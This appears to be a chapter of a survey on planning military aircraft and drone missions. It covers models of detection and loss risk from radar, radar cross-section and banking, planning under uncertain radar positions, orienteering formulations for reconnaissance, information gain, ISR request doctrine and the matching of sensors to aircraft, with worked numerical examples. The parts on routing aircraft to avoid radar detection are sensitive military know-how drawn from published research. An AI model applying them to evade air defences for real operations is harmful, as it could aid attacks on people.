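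Adding weighted chances in this way is valid even though a hit depends on tracking, because the total is an average penalty, and averages add whether or not the events are independent. But the weights are easy to misread, because every hit in this model follows tracking. A flight that ends in a hit therefore incurs both penalties, so equal weights make a hit twice as bad as tracking alone.

### What a route search has to remember

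Adding risks along the route is more of a problem. As Erlandsson and Niklasson note, several earlier models summed the momentary risk at each point, and Ögren and Winstrand objected in 2005 that the chances of surviving each stretch should be multiplied. Giving each segment a weight of −ln *p*, where *p* is the chance of surviving it, does this, but only if *p* is fixed for that segment. In the five-state model, *p* varies with whether the defence is tracking the aircraft when it arrives.

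Dijkstra's algorithm can therefore no longer keep only the best route found so far to each waypoint. Suppose one route reaches the edge of a weapon area with a 1 per cent chance of loss, but the defence is tracking every aircraft that survives. Another reaches it with a 2 per cent chance of loss, but the defence is unaware of the aircraft. A search for the lowest risk would keep the first route and discard the second. After one unit of time in the weapon area, by the rates above, the total chance of loss is 4.4 per cent on the first route and 2.1 per cent on the second.

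As with a fuel limit, the search has to keep more partial routes, and here it must also store all the state probabilities for each. Erlandsson and Niklasson avoid this by comparing finished routes. A planner could likewise generate a few dozen candidate routes using simple additive penalties, then rank them with the five-state model. However, the best route might not be among them.

### Attitude as well as position

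In the five-state model the risk depends on the area the aircraft is in and on what the defence already knows. For radar, it also matters which way the aircraft is facing. The strength of an echo depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears to the radar, and an aircraft can appear much larger from the side than from the front. Its attitude, meaning its heading, pitch and bank, determines which side the radar sees. In the model that Costley, Christensen and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity of Single-Pulse Radar Detection to Aircraft Pose Uncertainties*, use, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

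(radar cross-section) / (distance)⁴

A sixteenfold change in cross-section therefore matters as much as halving or doubling the distance.

Aircraft usually bank to turn, which tilts the wings and presents a different surface to the radar, so a bend in the route changes how visible the aircraft is while it turns. The bank it needs depends on its speed and on how tight the bend is. A planner that chooses the route before working out how the aircraft will fly it will get the exposure wrong. Kabamba, Meerkov and Zeitz (2005), in *Optimal UCAV Path Planning Under Missile Threats*, plan the route and the banking together for an uncrewed combat aircraft. Their method chooses the sideways acceleration at each moment, which determines both the turn and the bank. On a graph, the exposure along a segment would depend on the segment before it, so the nodes would have to record the direction of flight,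 as they do in *MOAR Planner*.

Their objective is also unusual. For every moment *t*, they average the probability *P* of tracking over the preceding period *T*, which is as long as the defence needs to respond and a missile needs to arrive. The method then looks for the path that minimizes the worst of these averages:

minimize the maximum over *t* of (1/*T*) ∫ *P*(τ) dτ, from *t* − *T* to *t*

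This objective addresses Gudaitis's objection to simple sums, since one long spell in view raises the worst average more than several short ones far apart. But it depends only on the worst period. Suppose one path has a single dangerous period with a 0.3 chance of loss, and a second has five periods with a 0.2 chance each. The second path scores better, although if the periods are independent the aircraft has only a 33 per cent chance of surviving it, against 70 per cent for the first. The objective is also meant for survival, and when the purpose is to go unnoticed, even a short spell of tracking may be too much.

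Kabamba and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with one radar, fixed arrival times and a simple ellipsoid for the aircraft's shape. The worst average on the path they found was about 0.16, although the whole path lay within the distance at which the radar would probably track a standard target. A planner that calculated risk from distance alone would have rated the entire path as dangerous. Their mathematical conditions don't identify a single best path, so the numerical method finds a good path but doesn't guarantee that it is the best.

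### When the estimates are uncertain

All these calculations treat the radars' positions and performance, and the aircraft's own position, as known. None of these is known exactly, and Erlandsson and Niklasson (2012) point out in *Calculating uncertainties in situation analysis for fighter aircraft combat survivability* that uncertain information about surrounding objects makes the result of the analysis uncertain too. Using the best guess for each quantity doesn't solve this. Suppose a radar is equally likely to be on either of two hills, and a route has a 0.02 chance of detection from one and 0.30 from the other. The overall chance of detection is 0.16, but a planner that places the radar halfway between the hills calculates the risk from a position where there is no radar.

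For smaller errors there is a quicker method, which Costley, Droge and colleagues (2022), in *Path Planning with Uncertainty for Aircraft Under Threat of Detection*, build into a planner. They calculate how strongly the probability of detection reacts to a small change in each uncertain quantity, and combine this with the likely size of the errors:

σ² = *A*ₐ*C*ₐ*A*ₐᵀ + *A*ᵣ*C*ᵣ*A*ᵣᵀ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the detection probability, the *A*s are the sensitivities and the *C*s describe the errors. The subscript *a* stands for the aircraft's position and attitude, and *r* for the radar's position and performance. The planner draws a polygon around each radar and finds the shortest path around the polygons. It accepts the path if the estimated probability plus a 3σ margin stays below 10 per cent for every radar at every moment. Otherwise it enlarges the polygons where the path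 failed and tries again.

They ran the planner on three simulated scenarios. In one, the aircraft loses satellite navigation for part of the flight and relies on inexpensive motion sensors, so its position estimate drifts. At its widest, the margin was 34.4 per cent of the estimated probability of detection, and the planner rejected a short path between two radars for a longer one around them. With better sensors, the margin shrank by 27.8 per cent and the short path became acceptable. The planner also found a path among six radars. For one stretch of the first scenario, the results of 500 random simulations closely matched those of the quick method. A journal version of the work, *Path planning with uncertainty for aircraft under threat of detection*, appeared in 2025.

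The planner minimizes distance while keeping the chance of detection below a limit, so it used the extra certainty from better sensors to shorten the route. When the margins were widest, the estimated chance of detection was nearly 9 per cent on the shorter route, compared with about 5 per cent on the longer one. Minimizing distance suits an urgent mission, but for a mission that must not be noticed, the staff would do better to minimize the chance of detection and set a limit on distance.

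The limit also applies to each moment separately, but a commander who asks for "less than 10 per cent" probably means the chance over the whole flight. If a radar has ten independent opportunities to detect the aircraft, each with an 8 per cent chance, every one is within the limit, yet the chance of at least one detection is 57 per cent.

The right margin also depends on the mission's purpose. For a single flight, the average chance of detection is what matters, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. There is more reason for caution when a series of flights is planned from the same estimates, because a misplaced radar affects all of them. Uncertainty can also matter more for one goal than for another. If the chance of loss after detection on route X is above 0.06 rather than the estimated 0.04, X is no longer safer than Y. The detection estimates, 0.5 and 0.15, would have to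 be much further off to change which route is less likely to be detected.

A margin covers errors about the radars on the map but not unknown radars, which is one reason to send cheap drones ahead to locate them. Erlandsson and Niklasson add that if the route crosses an unexpected weapon area, an aircraft is more likely to survive if the defence isn't tracking it. Their model assumes that sensor and weapon areas don't move and that the planner knows their exact positions. But *An Air-to-Ground Combat Survivability Model* says such models should represent uncertainty about both the locations of threats and their future actions. Yücel's master's thesis at Hacettepe University in Turkey, *Advanced Path Planning for Jet Fighter Aircrafts Utilizing Dynamic Threat Level Discrimination* (2026), likewise assumes that fighters face complicated and rapidly changing threats from modern air defences.

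### What a sighting gives away

Tracking can also reveal an aircraft's intentions, plans and capabilities, which may make later missions more dangerous. Erlandsson and Niklasson give this as a reason to put some weight on tracking. But a fixed weight treats a sighting over the bridge the same as one 50 miles away.

Suppose the defenders think a drone is equally likely to be interested in any of five places, so they give the bridge a 20 per cent chance. On route X, they have a 50 per cent chance of seeing the drone. Any sighting happens over open country, on a line that passes several of the five places, and raises their estimate for the bridge to 25 per cent. On route Y, they have a 15 per cent chance of seeing it, but any sighting happens over the bridge itself and raises the estimate to 90 per cent. The average rise is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points on X and 0.15 × 70 = 10.5 on Y. X now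 conceals the purpose better, although the defenders see the drone more than three times as often. If they reinforced the bridge only when they thought it was the likely target, they would never do so on X and would do so 15 per cent of the time on Y.

To minimize this quantity, a planner needs a model of what the observers believe and what they would infer from each sighting, not just a model of their radars. It must also account for earlier flights, because a planner that solves the same problem every morning will return the same route, and defenders who see the drone on that route three days running learn more than they would from any one flight. The drone's survival also matters, even if it is cheap, because defenders would learn more from a wreck beside the bridge with a camera in it than from most sightings.

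## Routes for missions that gather intelligence

The routes discussed so far had a destination chosen in advance, and the planner only had to minimize the distance, danger and expense of getting there. A flight that gathers intelligence also earns a reward, because each place the aircraft observes can reduce somebody's uncertainty. The planner has to account for this reward, because the drone starts and ends at its base, and minimizing distance, danger and expense alone would keep it on the ground.

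If there is only one place to observe, people can make it a compulsory waypoint. But if there are several places and the drone does not have enough fuel to reach them all, somebody has to leave some out. That choice depends on how valuable each place is to observe and where the places are relative to one another.

### Collecting the most value in a limited time

Operations researchers call this the orienteering problem, after a form of the sport in which runners have a fixed time to visit control points with different scores. If *v*ᵢ is the value of observing site *i*, *t*ᵢⱼ the time it takes to fly from *i* to *j*, and *T* the time available, the planner has to

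maximize Σ *v*ᵢ*y*ᵢ subject to Σ *t*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *T*

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the route visits site *i* and 0 if not, and *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the route goes directly from *i* to *j*. Further conditions make the route a single loop that includes the base and visits no site twice. Without them, the planner could count points for sites in a separate loop that the drone never reaches.

Suppose opposing troops might be at a mill, a ford or a quarry near the river, and the commander wants to know which of these they occupy. With invented values and flying times, the possible flights are:

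| Sites visited | Minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | 20 | 3 |
| Ford | 30 | 4 |
| Mill and ford | 35 | 7 |
| Quarry | 50 | 8 |
| Ford and quarry | 52 | 12 |
| Mill and quarry | 55 | 11 |
| All three | 57 | 15 |

With 45 minutes of flight time, the drone should visit the mill and the ford. With 50, it should skip both and go to the quarry. With 57, it can visit all three. More time can therefore remove sites from the best route as well as add them. In this example, the increase from 50 to 57 minutes nearly doubles the value of the flight.

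An ordinary shortest-path search can't solve this by treating rewards as negative distances, because it would send the drone back and forth between the mill and the ford, collecting the same rewards each time. To count each reward once, the search has to record which sites the drone has already visited, and 20 sites have more than a million possible combinations. For large problems, planners therefore often settle for a good route they can find quickly.

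### What another look is worth

One way to calculate the value of an observation is its information gain, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty on average. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the chance that troops occupy a site is *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain.

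Suppose there is an even chance that someone is at the mill, and the drone's sensor is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not anyone is there. After one look, its answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The uncertainty falls from 1 bit to *H*(0.9), which is about 0.47 bits, so the look removes about 0.53 bits.

An independent second look agrees with the first 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The shared answer then has a 98.8 per cent chance of being correct, and the entropy falls to 0.095. In the other 18 per cent of cases they disagree, so the odds are even and the entropy returns to 1. The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.26, so the second look removes another 0.21 bits. A third would remove another 0.12.

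Because of these diminishing returns, a drone with time for two looks gains more information by looking once at the mill and once at the ford (1.06 bits) than by looking twice at the mill (0.74 bits). If the staff already think it 95 per cent likely that troops are at the mill, one look there gains only about 0.12 bits. A second look also has to be independent of the first. A photograph from the same height and angle may miss the same troops under the same camouflage net and so add nothing.

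However, bits measure uncertainty, not how much the answer matters. Suppose trucks can cross a river at the mill or the ford. The commander will use a crossing only if the chance of troops there is below 5 per cent. One report that the mill is empty lowers the chance from 50 to 10 per cent, which is still too high. Two such reports lower it to 1.2 per cent. If the drone looks once at each site, it gains the most bits but cannot bring the chance below 5 per cent at either crossing. If it looks twice at one site, it gains fewer bits but has a 41 per cent chance of showing that the crossing is safe enough to use. A planner can take this into account only if somebody has given it the 5 per cent threshold or values that reflect it.

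### Finding, confirming and learning a routine

The value of an observation also depends on the kind of question it is meant to answer. For finding something, a wide sweep with a mediocre view is better than a narrow sweep with a good one. Suppose a radio truck is equally likely to be at any of 16 places, and a drone has 40 minutes to look for it. From high up, the drone can check ten places and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the truck if it is at one of them. From low down, it can check only four but has a 99 per cent chance. The high sweep finds the truck half the time (10/16 × 0.8), and the low one about a quarter of the time.

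Now suppose a witness has seen the truck at the quarry, and the staff think it 80 per cent likely that it is still there. If the drone looks from high up and sees nothing, that chance falls to 44 per cent. If it sees nothing from low down, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. One close look is therefore enough to confirm or refute the report, and the drone may not need the rest of its 40 minutes.

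The drone has to watch for a long time to learn a routine. If convoys cross the bridge at random, once every three hours on average, a jet that films for two minutes has a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. A drone that watches for 40 minutes has a 20 per cent chance, and it needs about seven hours to reach 90 per cent. Even then, the staff would know only that a convoy had crossed, not whether convoys cross at the same time every night. Wolf (2009), in the US Air War College paper *ISR* (short for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), writes of the "persistent stare" that analysts need to establish a pattern of life. Each extra hour of film may at first be more useful than the last, because a single hour shows little about a daily routine. However, the longer the drone stays, the more likely somebody is to notice what it is watching.

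In an orienteering problem for a search mission, many sites each have a small value. If the mission is to confirm something at one site, that site has a large value, which the drone collects only from close by. If the mission is to observe a routine, the value depends on how long the drone stays at the site, so the planner must also choose that time.

### When one reading says something about the next place

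Many things that aircraft observe are spread over an area, unlike separate sites such as a mill and a quarry, where observing one reveals nothing about the other. In *Mission planning for emergency rapid mapping with drones*, Glock and Meyer (2022) plan drone flights to map smoke or gas for the fire service after large fires and chemical accidents. Concentrations at neighbouring places tend to be similar, so readings close together add less information than readings far apart.

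They describe the area with a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown concentrations as normally distributed quantities that are more strongly correlated the closer together they are. If Σ_VV is the table of covariances between all places V, and the drone takes readings at the places S, the remaining uncertainty is

Σ_VV − Σ_VS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SV

If two places have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, an exact reading at one leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance at the other. When ρ is 0.9, that fraction is 0.19, so a drone that flies on to the second place gains only 19 per cent of what it would have gained by going there first.

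This formula depends on where the drone takes readings but not on their values, so a planner can score a whole route before take-off. This is harder for yes-or-no questions. A third look at the mill is worth 0.53 bits after two contradictory reports but only 0.03 after two matching ones, so the best route depends on what the drone sees along the way.

Glock and Meyer compare three ways to survey a square about 2.5 kilometres across. The drones they consider can fly for up to about 40 minutes, and often less in practice. The first route covers all the ground but takes too long. The second collects the highest total priority within a realistic flight time, but the drone flies straight to the most important area and stays there. The third, which they prefer, includes all the high-priority areas and also spreads readings over the rest, which makes the map more accurate. Flying time is only a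 limit, and the planner looks for the most informative route within it rather than the shortest one.

The priorities depend on how likely contamination is and how many people it could affect, following guidelines from Germany's civil protection office, because the map has to be most accurate where people may need help. The model assumes that neither the gas nor the priorities change during the flight. This is reasonable for a short flight over a fire, but less so for a flight to observe troops, who may leave when they hear a drone.

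### Planners for military observation

Chanthery, Barbier and Farges (2005), in *Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, plan observation flights over dangerous areas for a long-endurance drone. Their planner selects and orders the areas to observe, and optimizes the drone's speed on each leg. It weighs the profit from the observations against danger, fuel and time. They describe this as a harder version of the orienteering problem, because the profit and danger at each stage depend on the route so far.

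One reason the order of visits can matter is that the drone may not survive to make its later observations. Suppose two areas are worth 10 points each, and the drone has a 99 per cent chance of surviving one and an 80 per cent chance of surviving the other. If it transmits its pictures as it leaves each area, it earns an average of 17.8 points by visiting the safer one first and 15.9 by visiting the more dangerous one first. If it has to carry all the pictures home, it averages 15.8 in either order, even if the flight home is safe. In the test mission that Chanthery and colleagues use, one area is out of range of the ground station, so the route includes a separate point for transmitting.

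On a map with two areas, Chanthery and colleagues' reference planner found an acceptable route in 2 seconds and finished searching in 60. A different search order shortened the full search to 15 seconds. When the operator added a third area during the flight, the planner produced a new plan in about 1.5 seconds. If the expected costs of a mission exceed the expected profits, the system informs the operator instead of starting it. This comparison requires someone to value a photograph and the loss of a drone on the same scale. Chanthery and colleagues express one difference between two plans as about 18 per cent of the price of the system.

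A master's thesis at Aalto University, *Optimal route of military aircraft in multi-stage surveillance, reconnaissance and target acquisition*, deals with a later stage, when people have already listed the target points and the aircraft has a task at each. Puustinen was its advisor, and four of its five objectives resemble his. The new one, "task reliability", is a penalty that represents how uncertain a task's success is when the aircraft doesn't view the target from the best distance and angles. This objective favors routes that photograph the bridge from the side if the pier is visible only from there.

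The thesis divides the problem into two phases because the number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of targets. Ten targets can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders. In phase 1, the program fixes the order of the targets by solving a simplified routing problem on a flat map. In phase 2, a modified A* search finds a three-dimensional route that visits them in that order, taking into account the five costs and requirements on altitude, radio contact and sensors. This makes missions with many targets manageable, but phase 2 can't correct a poor order. For example, if a hill hides the second target from the direction of the first, the flat map may not show that the aircraft should visit them in the reverse order.

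The thesis tests the method on three example missions with different types of aircraft, which can include aeroplanes, helicopters and drones. It reports that the routes are optimal, realistic, easy to understand and quick enough to compute. They can be optimal only for the order from phase 1 and the chosen balance between the costs. The method doesn't decide whether a target is worth visiting, so it suits a commander who has already decided that.

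### Whether to request a place or ask a question

Military writers disagree about whether a unit that wants intelligence should name the places to observe or state the question it needs answered. *An Evolution in Intelligence Doctrine* (Haley, 2012) describes the traditional American system, in which units submit places to observe and headquarters rank them. Of 1,000 requests, the top 200 might get "priority 100", and collection managers then match aircraft to the list. These ranks can't serve as values in an orienteering problem, because they don't show how many lower-priority requests are worth one higher-priority request.

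Brown (2014) argues in *Strategy for Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* that units should state the problem they need to solve. His main example is the search for roadside bombs in Iraq with the U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. Analysts compared two photographs of the same road, hoping to see where someone had buried a bomb in the meantime. Collection managers treated all these requests as equally important and spread the flights across the country. The second photograph therefore came four or five days after the first, although insurgents often set off their bombs within hours of planting them. Brown reports little to no evidence that the method found a single bomb, yet the flights went on for nearly five years. A request counted as satisfied once the aircraft had taken the picture, and the managers kept trying to raise the low share of satisfied requests.

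The list also didn't show that each photograph in a pair was nearly useless without the other. Suppose an aircraft can take ten photographs a day and there are 50 stretches of road. If every photograph earns a point, a planner may well photograph each stretch once every five days. If only a pair taken within a few hours earns anything, it should photograph five stretches twice in a day. Which five depends on who will be driving where, and a list of equally important places doesn't show that. Brown notes that of five units with the same kind of request, four might have no movement planned.

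Brown thinks the failure would have been obvious if the staff had stated an objective, such as warning convoys by telling ground units where bombs probably were. Starting from the problem can also lead to a different use of reconnaissance. In early 2012 one Marine unit spent 80 per cent of its reconnaissance effort studying the network of people behind the bombs, and Brown counts this as a success.

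Haley's alternative is the mission type order, which states what the commander wants to achieve and lets the people who run reconnaissance flights choose the method. He helped to coordinate some of the first such flights for conventional forces in Afghanistan, during Operation Moshtarak in 2010. Once, a convoy hit several bombs and changed its route before the U-2 arrived to support it. The crews replaced all the aircraft's targets within minutes, whereas adding a single target under the traditional process very often took more than half an hour.

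Lists of places also have advantages. Haley accepts that they work well enough in fairly stable areas and let a commander cover as much ground as possible. He also admits that when headquarters lend an aircraft to one unit for weeks, other units may not get the few pictures they asked for. Specific requests are also easier to combine, since three units that want a photograph of the same bridge need only one flight. Wolf argues that this efficiency matters when aircraft are scarce, although it can't make up for observing the wrong things.

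Others doubt that the form of the request is the main problem. US Army doctrine already connects places to questions. The manual *ATP 2-01* (2014) links a commander's priority questions to indicators and then to specific information requirements. For the bridge, the question might be whether it can carry trucks, the indicator might be heavy vehicles crossing it, and the specific requirement might be a film of its far end between four and six in the morning. In *Stop Bombing Dirt*, Nesselhuf (2019) blames a lack of trained staff. During his deployment to Afghanistan in 2017 and 2018, only two of seven conventional brigades had enough people managing collection, and in the best-staffed team one member in seven had relevant experience or training. A team with so little training would probably write poor questions as well as poor lists.

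The evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Brown and Haley both draw on operations in which they took part, and neither compares similar units that used different kinds of request. The Marines in Moshtarak also had several aircraft available for weeks or months, which might have helped them whatever form their orders took. The case against counting satisfied requests is stronger. Haugh and Leonard (2017), in *Improving Outcomes*, point out that flights, images and hours of video are often counted because the data are easy to collect, but these counts rarely show whether anyone learned what they needed to know. They propose rating each intelligence product by how much it advances knowledge, which is similar to information gain.

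A request can also include both the place to observe and the reason for observing it. Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007), in *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, propose linking every target to the top-level objectives it serves, so that staff can quickly compare a new target with the planned ones. In *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (2007), they also take into account the chance that the observation will succeed, given factors such as weather and concealment. For example, if a site is worth 10 points but cloud leaves a 30 per cent chance of a usable picture, a visit yields 3 points on average. A site worth 5 points with a 90 per cent chance yields 4.5. Planners using a priority list would still send the aircraft to the first site.

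## Choosing the aircraft together with the route

The value of visiting a site depends partly on which aircraft goes there, because cloud that spoils most photographs makes little difference to an imaging radar. Nearly everything else in the planner's graph also depends partly on the aircraft. A faster aircraft flies each segment in less time, and one with a longer range can use segments that would leave another without enough fuel to get home. An aircraft with a better camera may not need to fly the last segment, because it can photograph the bridge from ten kilometres away.

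An aircraft's visibility to radar can determine whether it can use a route. Suppose two radars stand 60 kilometres apart and each detects an aircraft up to 40 kilometres away. Their areas overlap, so the aircraft can't pass between them undetected. In the model that Costley and colleagues use, the same radars detect an aircraft with a sixteenth of the first one's radar cross-section only within 20 kilometres, which leaves a gap 20 kilometres wide.

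People who choose the aircraft first and the route second can therefore miss the best pair. The chances of detection in this example are invented, and the distances are for the round trip.

| Aircraft | Direct route (80 km) | Valley route (130 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone (range 100 km) | 0.20 | Out of range |
| Large drone (range 400 km) | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Staff who want to avoid detection and choose the aircraft first might compare the drones on the direct route and pick the small one because it is harder to see. The small drone can't fly through the valley, so their best remaining plan has a 20 per cent chance of detection, twice that of sending the large drone through the valley. Choosing the route first can also fail. If the staff choose the valley and then find that the large drone is under repair, no aircraft can fly that route, although the small drone could have flown the direct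 one.

For a single task, a planner can avoid this by running the route search once for each aircraft, with that aircraft's own times, fuel use and risks, and comparing the results. The jet and drone example was a small case of this, since each option paired an aircraft with a route. Royset and colleagues needed 80 seconds for their slowest problems, and at that rate ten aircraft would take less than 15 minutes. But the number of searches grows quickly if each aircraft can carry several sensors and there are many tasks. It then helps to rule out combinations that couldn't do the job on any route.

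### From purpose to capabilities

The staff need to work out what the purpose requires of an aircraft before they know what to rule out. *The Military Missions and Means Framework* (Sheehan, Deitz and colleagues, 2003) describes a procedure for this. Sheehan and colleagues complain that American defence programmes concentrate on equipment without linking it properly to the missions it is for. Their framework describes an operation on seven levels, illustrated here with the bridge.

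| Level | Content | For the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Purpose | Learn whether trucks can cross tomorrow |
| 6 | Circumstances | Hills, low cloud, observers on the far bank |
| 5 | Place and time | The bridge, before dusk |
| 4 | Tasks | Photograph the piers |
| 3 | Capabilities | Get there and back, show cracks from the side, transmit pictures |
| 2 | Forces | A drone with a movable camera, and its crew |
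| 1 | Interactions | Light reaches the camera, and radar waves bounce off the drone |

The staff first turn the purpose into tasks and give each task a standard, such as showing any crack wider than two centimetres. They then work out which capabilities the tasks need, and only after that choose the forces. Sheehan and colleagues recommend describing capabilities without mentioning any particular unit or weapon. Specifying "a drone" at level 3 would therefore be a mistake, because it would exclude a soldier with a telescope.

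The effects of an event pass up through the levels. If hail jams the camera mount (level 1), the camera can't tilt (level 2), the drone can't show the piers from the side (level 3) and the task fails (level 4). Comparing each result with its standard shows where the plan failed. The framework also gives the opponent a purpose, tasks and forces, since both sides affect the outcome.

The framework's four formal steps connect only levels 1 to 4. People link purpose to tasks themselves, in what the military calls mission analysis, so the comparison with standards can't reveal that they chose the wrong task.

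### Matching sensors and aircraft to a task

In *An Ontology-Centric Approach to Sensor-Mission Assignment*, Gomez, Preece and colleagues turned this framework into software. The software uses an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms by their relations to one another so that a program can draw conclusions from them. Their ontology defines a combat drone as a drone that provides firepower, so when they enter the Predator B only as a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone with firepower, the program infers that it is also a combat drone. This is useful because existing catalogues classify drones inconsistently, some by size, some by altitude and some by task.

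The program starts from the capabilities a task requires and looks for combinations that meet three conditions:

- The sensor collects the kind of information the task needs.
- The aircraft suits the task, for example in its range and its ability to survive.
- The aircraft can carry the sensor.

The sensor, the aircraft and the flying height have to suit one another. The best sensor for the task may be too heavy for the best aircraft, or may work poorly at the height where that aircraft flies.

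If a task requires infrared vision and night reconnaissance, a night reconnaissance aircraft with a cooled infrared camera qualifies, because that camera is a kind of infrared camera. An aircraft listed with "night vision" doesn't qualify, because the term is broader and may not mean infrared. A radar that works at night meets only one of the two requirements. These rules prevent unsuitable matches, but they also exclude the radar when it could have provided the information the commander needed.

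If no single aircraft has everything a task needs, the program combines several. For a task that needs constant surveillance, infrared images and intercepted signals, it finds three packages and ranks them by cost. The cheapest is one Predator B with both sensors. The others use two aircraft each, and the most expensive includes a Global Hawk, which costs twice as much as any other aircraft in the example. The program discards any package that would still meet the requirements with one of its aircraft removed. This saves money but removes backup aircraft, which are worth the extra cost for some purposes. If two drones each have an independent 90 per cent chance of completing a task, the chance that at least one will complete it is 99 per cent.

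The program can check whether an aircraft has a long range, but it doesn't search for a route. Gomez and colleagues report that feedback from prospective British and American users showed a need to better account for the cost of getting aircraft to the area. A staff that took the cheapest match and then planned its route would again be choosing the aircraft first. Matching works better as a filter, followed by a route search for every combination that passes. Gomez and colleagues use matching to narrow the later search for an allocation.

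### Requests that leave the sensor open

The same feedback showed that users wanted to request what they needed to know, such as whether there are vehicles at a certain place. The program instead made them choose a type of intelligence, such as imagery, which partly determines the sensor. Preece, Pizzocaro and colleagues (2009), in *Knowledge-Driven Agile Sensor-Mission Assignment*, therefore had users specify whether they want to detect, distinguish or identify something, what it is, and where.

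To translate this into capabilities, the program uses the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 9 and shows how good an image has to be for a given purpose. For example, analysts can detect certain types of vehicle in an ordinary image rated 4 or a radar image rated 6, so the program looks for aircraft and sensors that can supply either. The published scale covers only imagery, so Preece and colleagues added a rule that microphones can also detect vehicles.

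In their example, troops need to detect vehicles near a border. Either one drone with a camera or two arrays of microphones on the ground can cover the area. There are two drones but only one working camera, so only one drone can do the job. If other troops need to watch a supply route at the same time, the drone can cover one place and the microphones the other. The microphones can also take over if the drone fails. A user who had asked for imagery would never have seen the options that use microphones. For the bridge, too, it may be best not to use an aircraft.

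"Detect vehicles" is still a task, not a purpose, so the request doesn't show whether the troops need the answer within minutes or by evening.

### Which tasks to leave out

When there aren't enough aircraft for every task, somebody has to decide which tasks to drop. Gomez and colleagues give each task a profit for its importance and a demand for the resources it needs. Each aircraft can serve only one task, and the program maximizes the total profit, counting only tasks whose demand is met. This can leave out the most important task. Suppose there are three identical aircraft. Task A has a profit of 10 and needs all three. Tasks B and C have a profit of 6 each and need one and two aircraft respectively. The program serves B and C, for a total of 12. If A were a hostage rescue, a commander who wanted it served would have to give it a much higher profit or make it compulsory.

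Preece and colleagues tried an auction in which missions bid for bundles of aircraft and sensors. A mission bids its full profit for a bundle that meets its demand and fits its budget, and proportionally less for one that meets only part of the demand. If the bundle meets less than a minimum share, the mission bids nothing. The number of possible bids grew so fast that the algorithm couldn't solve their test scenario. It succeeded when each mission bid only for its best bundle, but this shortcut can waste resources. If the border mission and the supply route mission both bid only for the drone, one of them gets nothing and the microphones go unused.

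Planning software needs a basis for setting the profits. Preece and colleagues suggest that users could indicate a priority. They leave open whether software could sometimes infer the priority from the type of mission, since a hostage rescue would normally rank above environmental monitoring.

### Several drones and several tasks

These allocation methods don't plan routes. Ramirez Atencia, Del Ser and Camacho (2024), in *Weighted Strategies to Guide a Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Multi-UAV Mission Planning*, choose aircraft and routes in one search. Each candidate plan specifies which drones do each task and in what order, which sensors they use, which ground station controls them, and whether they fly each leg fast and low or slowly and high to save fuel. For every candidate, the program calculates paths around no-fly zones and the time and fuel they take. An assignment that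 looks good on a map therefore scores badly if the drone has to make a long detour.

Their missions involve four types of drone, and engineers at the aircraft manufacturer Airbus specified the flight procedures. One illustrated mission has 8 drones and 16 tasks, 4 of which several drones can share. By their formula, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to assign the drones and 21 trillion ways to order the tasks. The program can't check them all, so it uses an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm starts with random plans, repeatedly combines and alters them, and keeps the non-dominated ones that satisfy the limits.

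Random changes mostly produce invalid plans in a space this large. Ramirez Atencia and colleagues therefore weight the random choices towards nearby drones, nearby ground stations and fewer drones per task. In one version, the weights by order of distance are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the nearest of three drones has a 55 per cent chance of getting the task. They report that this notably speeds up the search. More distant drones still have a chance because the nearest may be the only one that can reach another task. Preferring fewer drones might be less helpful for an urgent mission, where the best plans probably use many.

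The program minimizes seven quantities: cost, finishing time, risk, the number of drones, fuel, total flight time and total distance. Finishing time and cost conflict because adding drones shortens the mission but increases total flight time. Suppose one drone needs two hours to map an area half an hour from the base, and each drone costs 1,000 per hour of flight. If *n* drones share the work equally, the mission takes 60 + 120/*n* minutes, and they fly for 60*n* + 120 minutes in total.

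| Drones | Finishing time (minutes) | Total flight time (minutes) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 120 | 240 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 5,000 |
| 4 | 90 | 360 | 6,000 |

The drones share the mapping, but each makes its own trip there and back. The second drone saves an hour for 1,000, while the fourth saves only ten minutes for the same price. Ramirez Atencia and colleagues expect more drones to reduce the total distance as well. That can happen if the drones start from different bases, each close to some of the tasks, but from a single base every extra drone adds a trip. The researchers also expect plans with few drones to be riskier, perhaps because each drone flies longer and lands with less fuel.

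Two of the objectives, risk and finishing time, need care on a military mission. "Risk" here averages four safety problems: landing with little fuel, flying close to the ground, leaving the ground station's coverage and flying close to another drone. It leaves out the danger of being seen or shot at. Flying low counts as a risk, although it may be the best way to stay hidden. The finishing time is when the last drone lands, but a commander waiting for pictures cares when they arrive. If one plan delivers the last picture after 60 minutes and lands after 120, and another delivers it after 70 and lands after 90, the second counts as faster.

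### Ranking the plans for an operator

With seven objectives, hundreds of plans can be non-dominated. Ramirez-Atencia, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Camacho (2024), in *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support*, describe a system that helps an operator choose between them. Its search concentrates on "knee points", plans where a small gain on one objective would mean a large loss on others. This reduces hundreds of plans to tens, but 38 still remained for a test mission with only eight tasks and five drones. The system then ranks the plans and removes near-duplicates.

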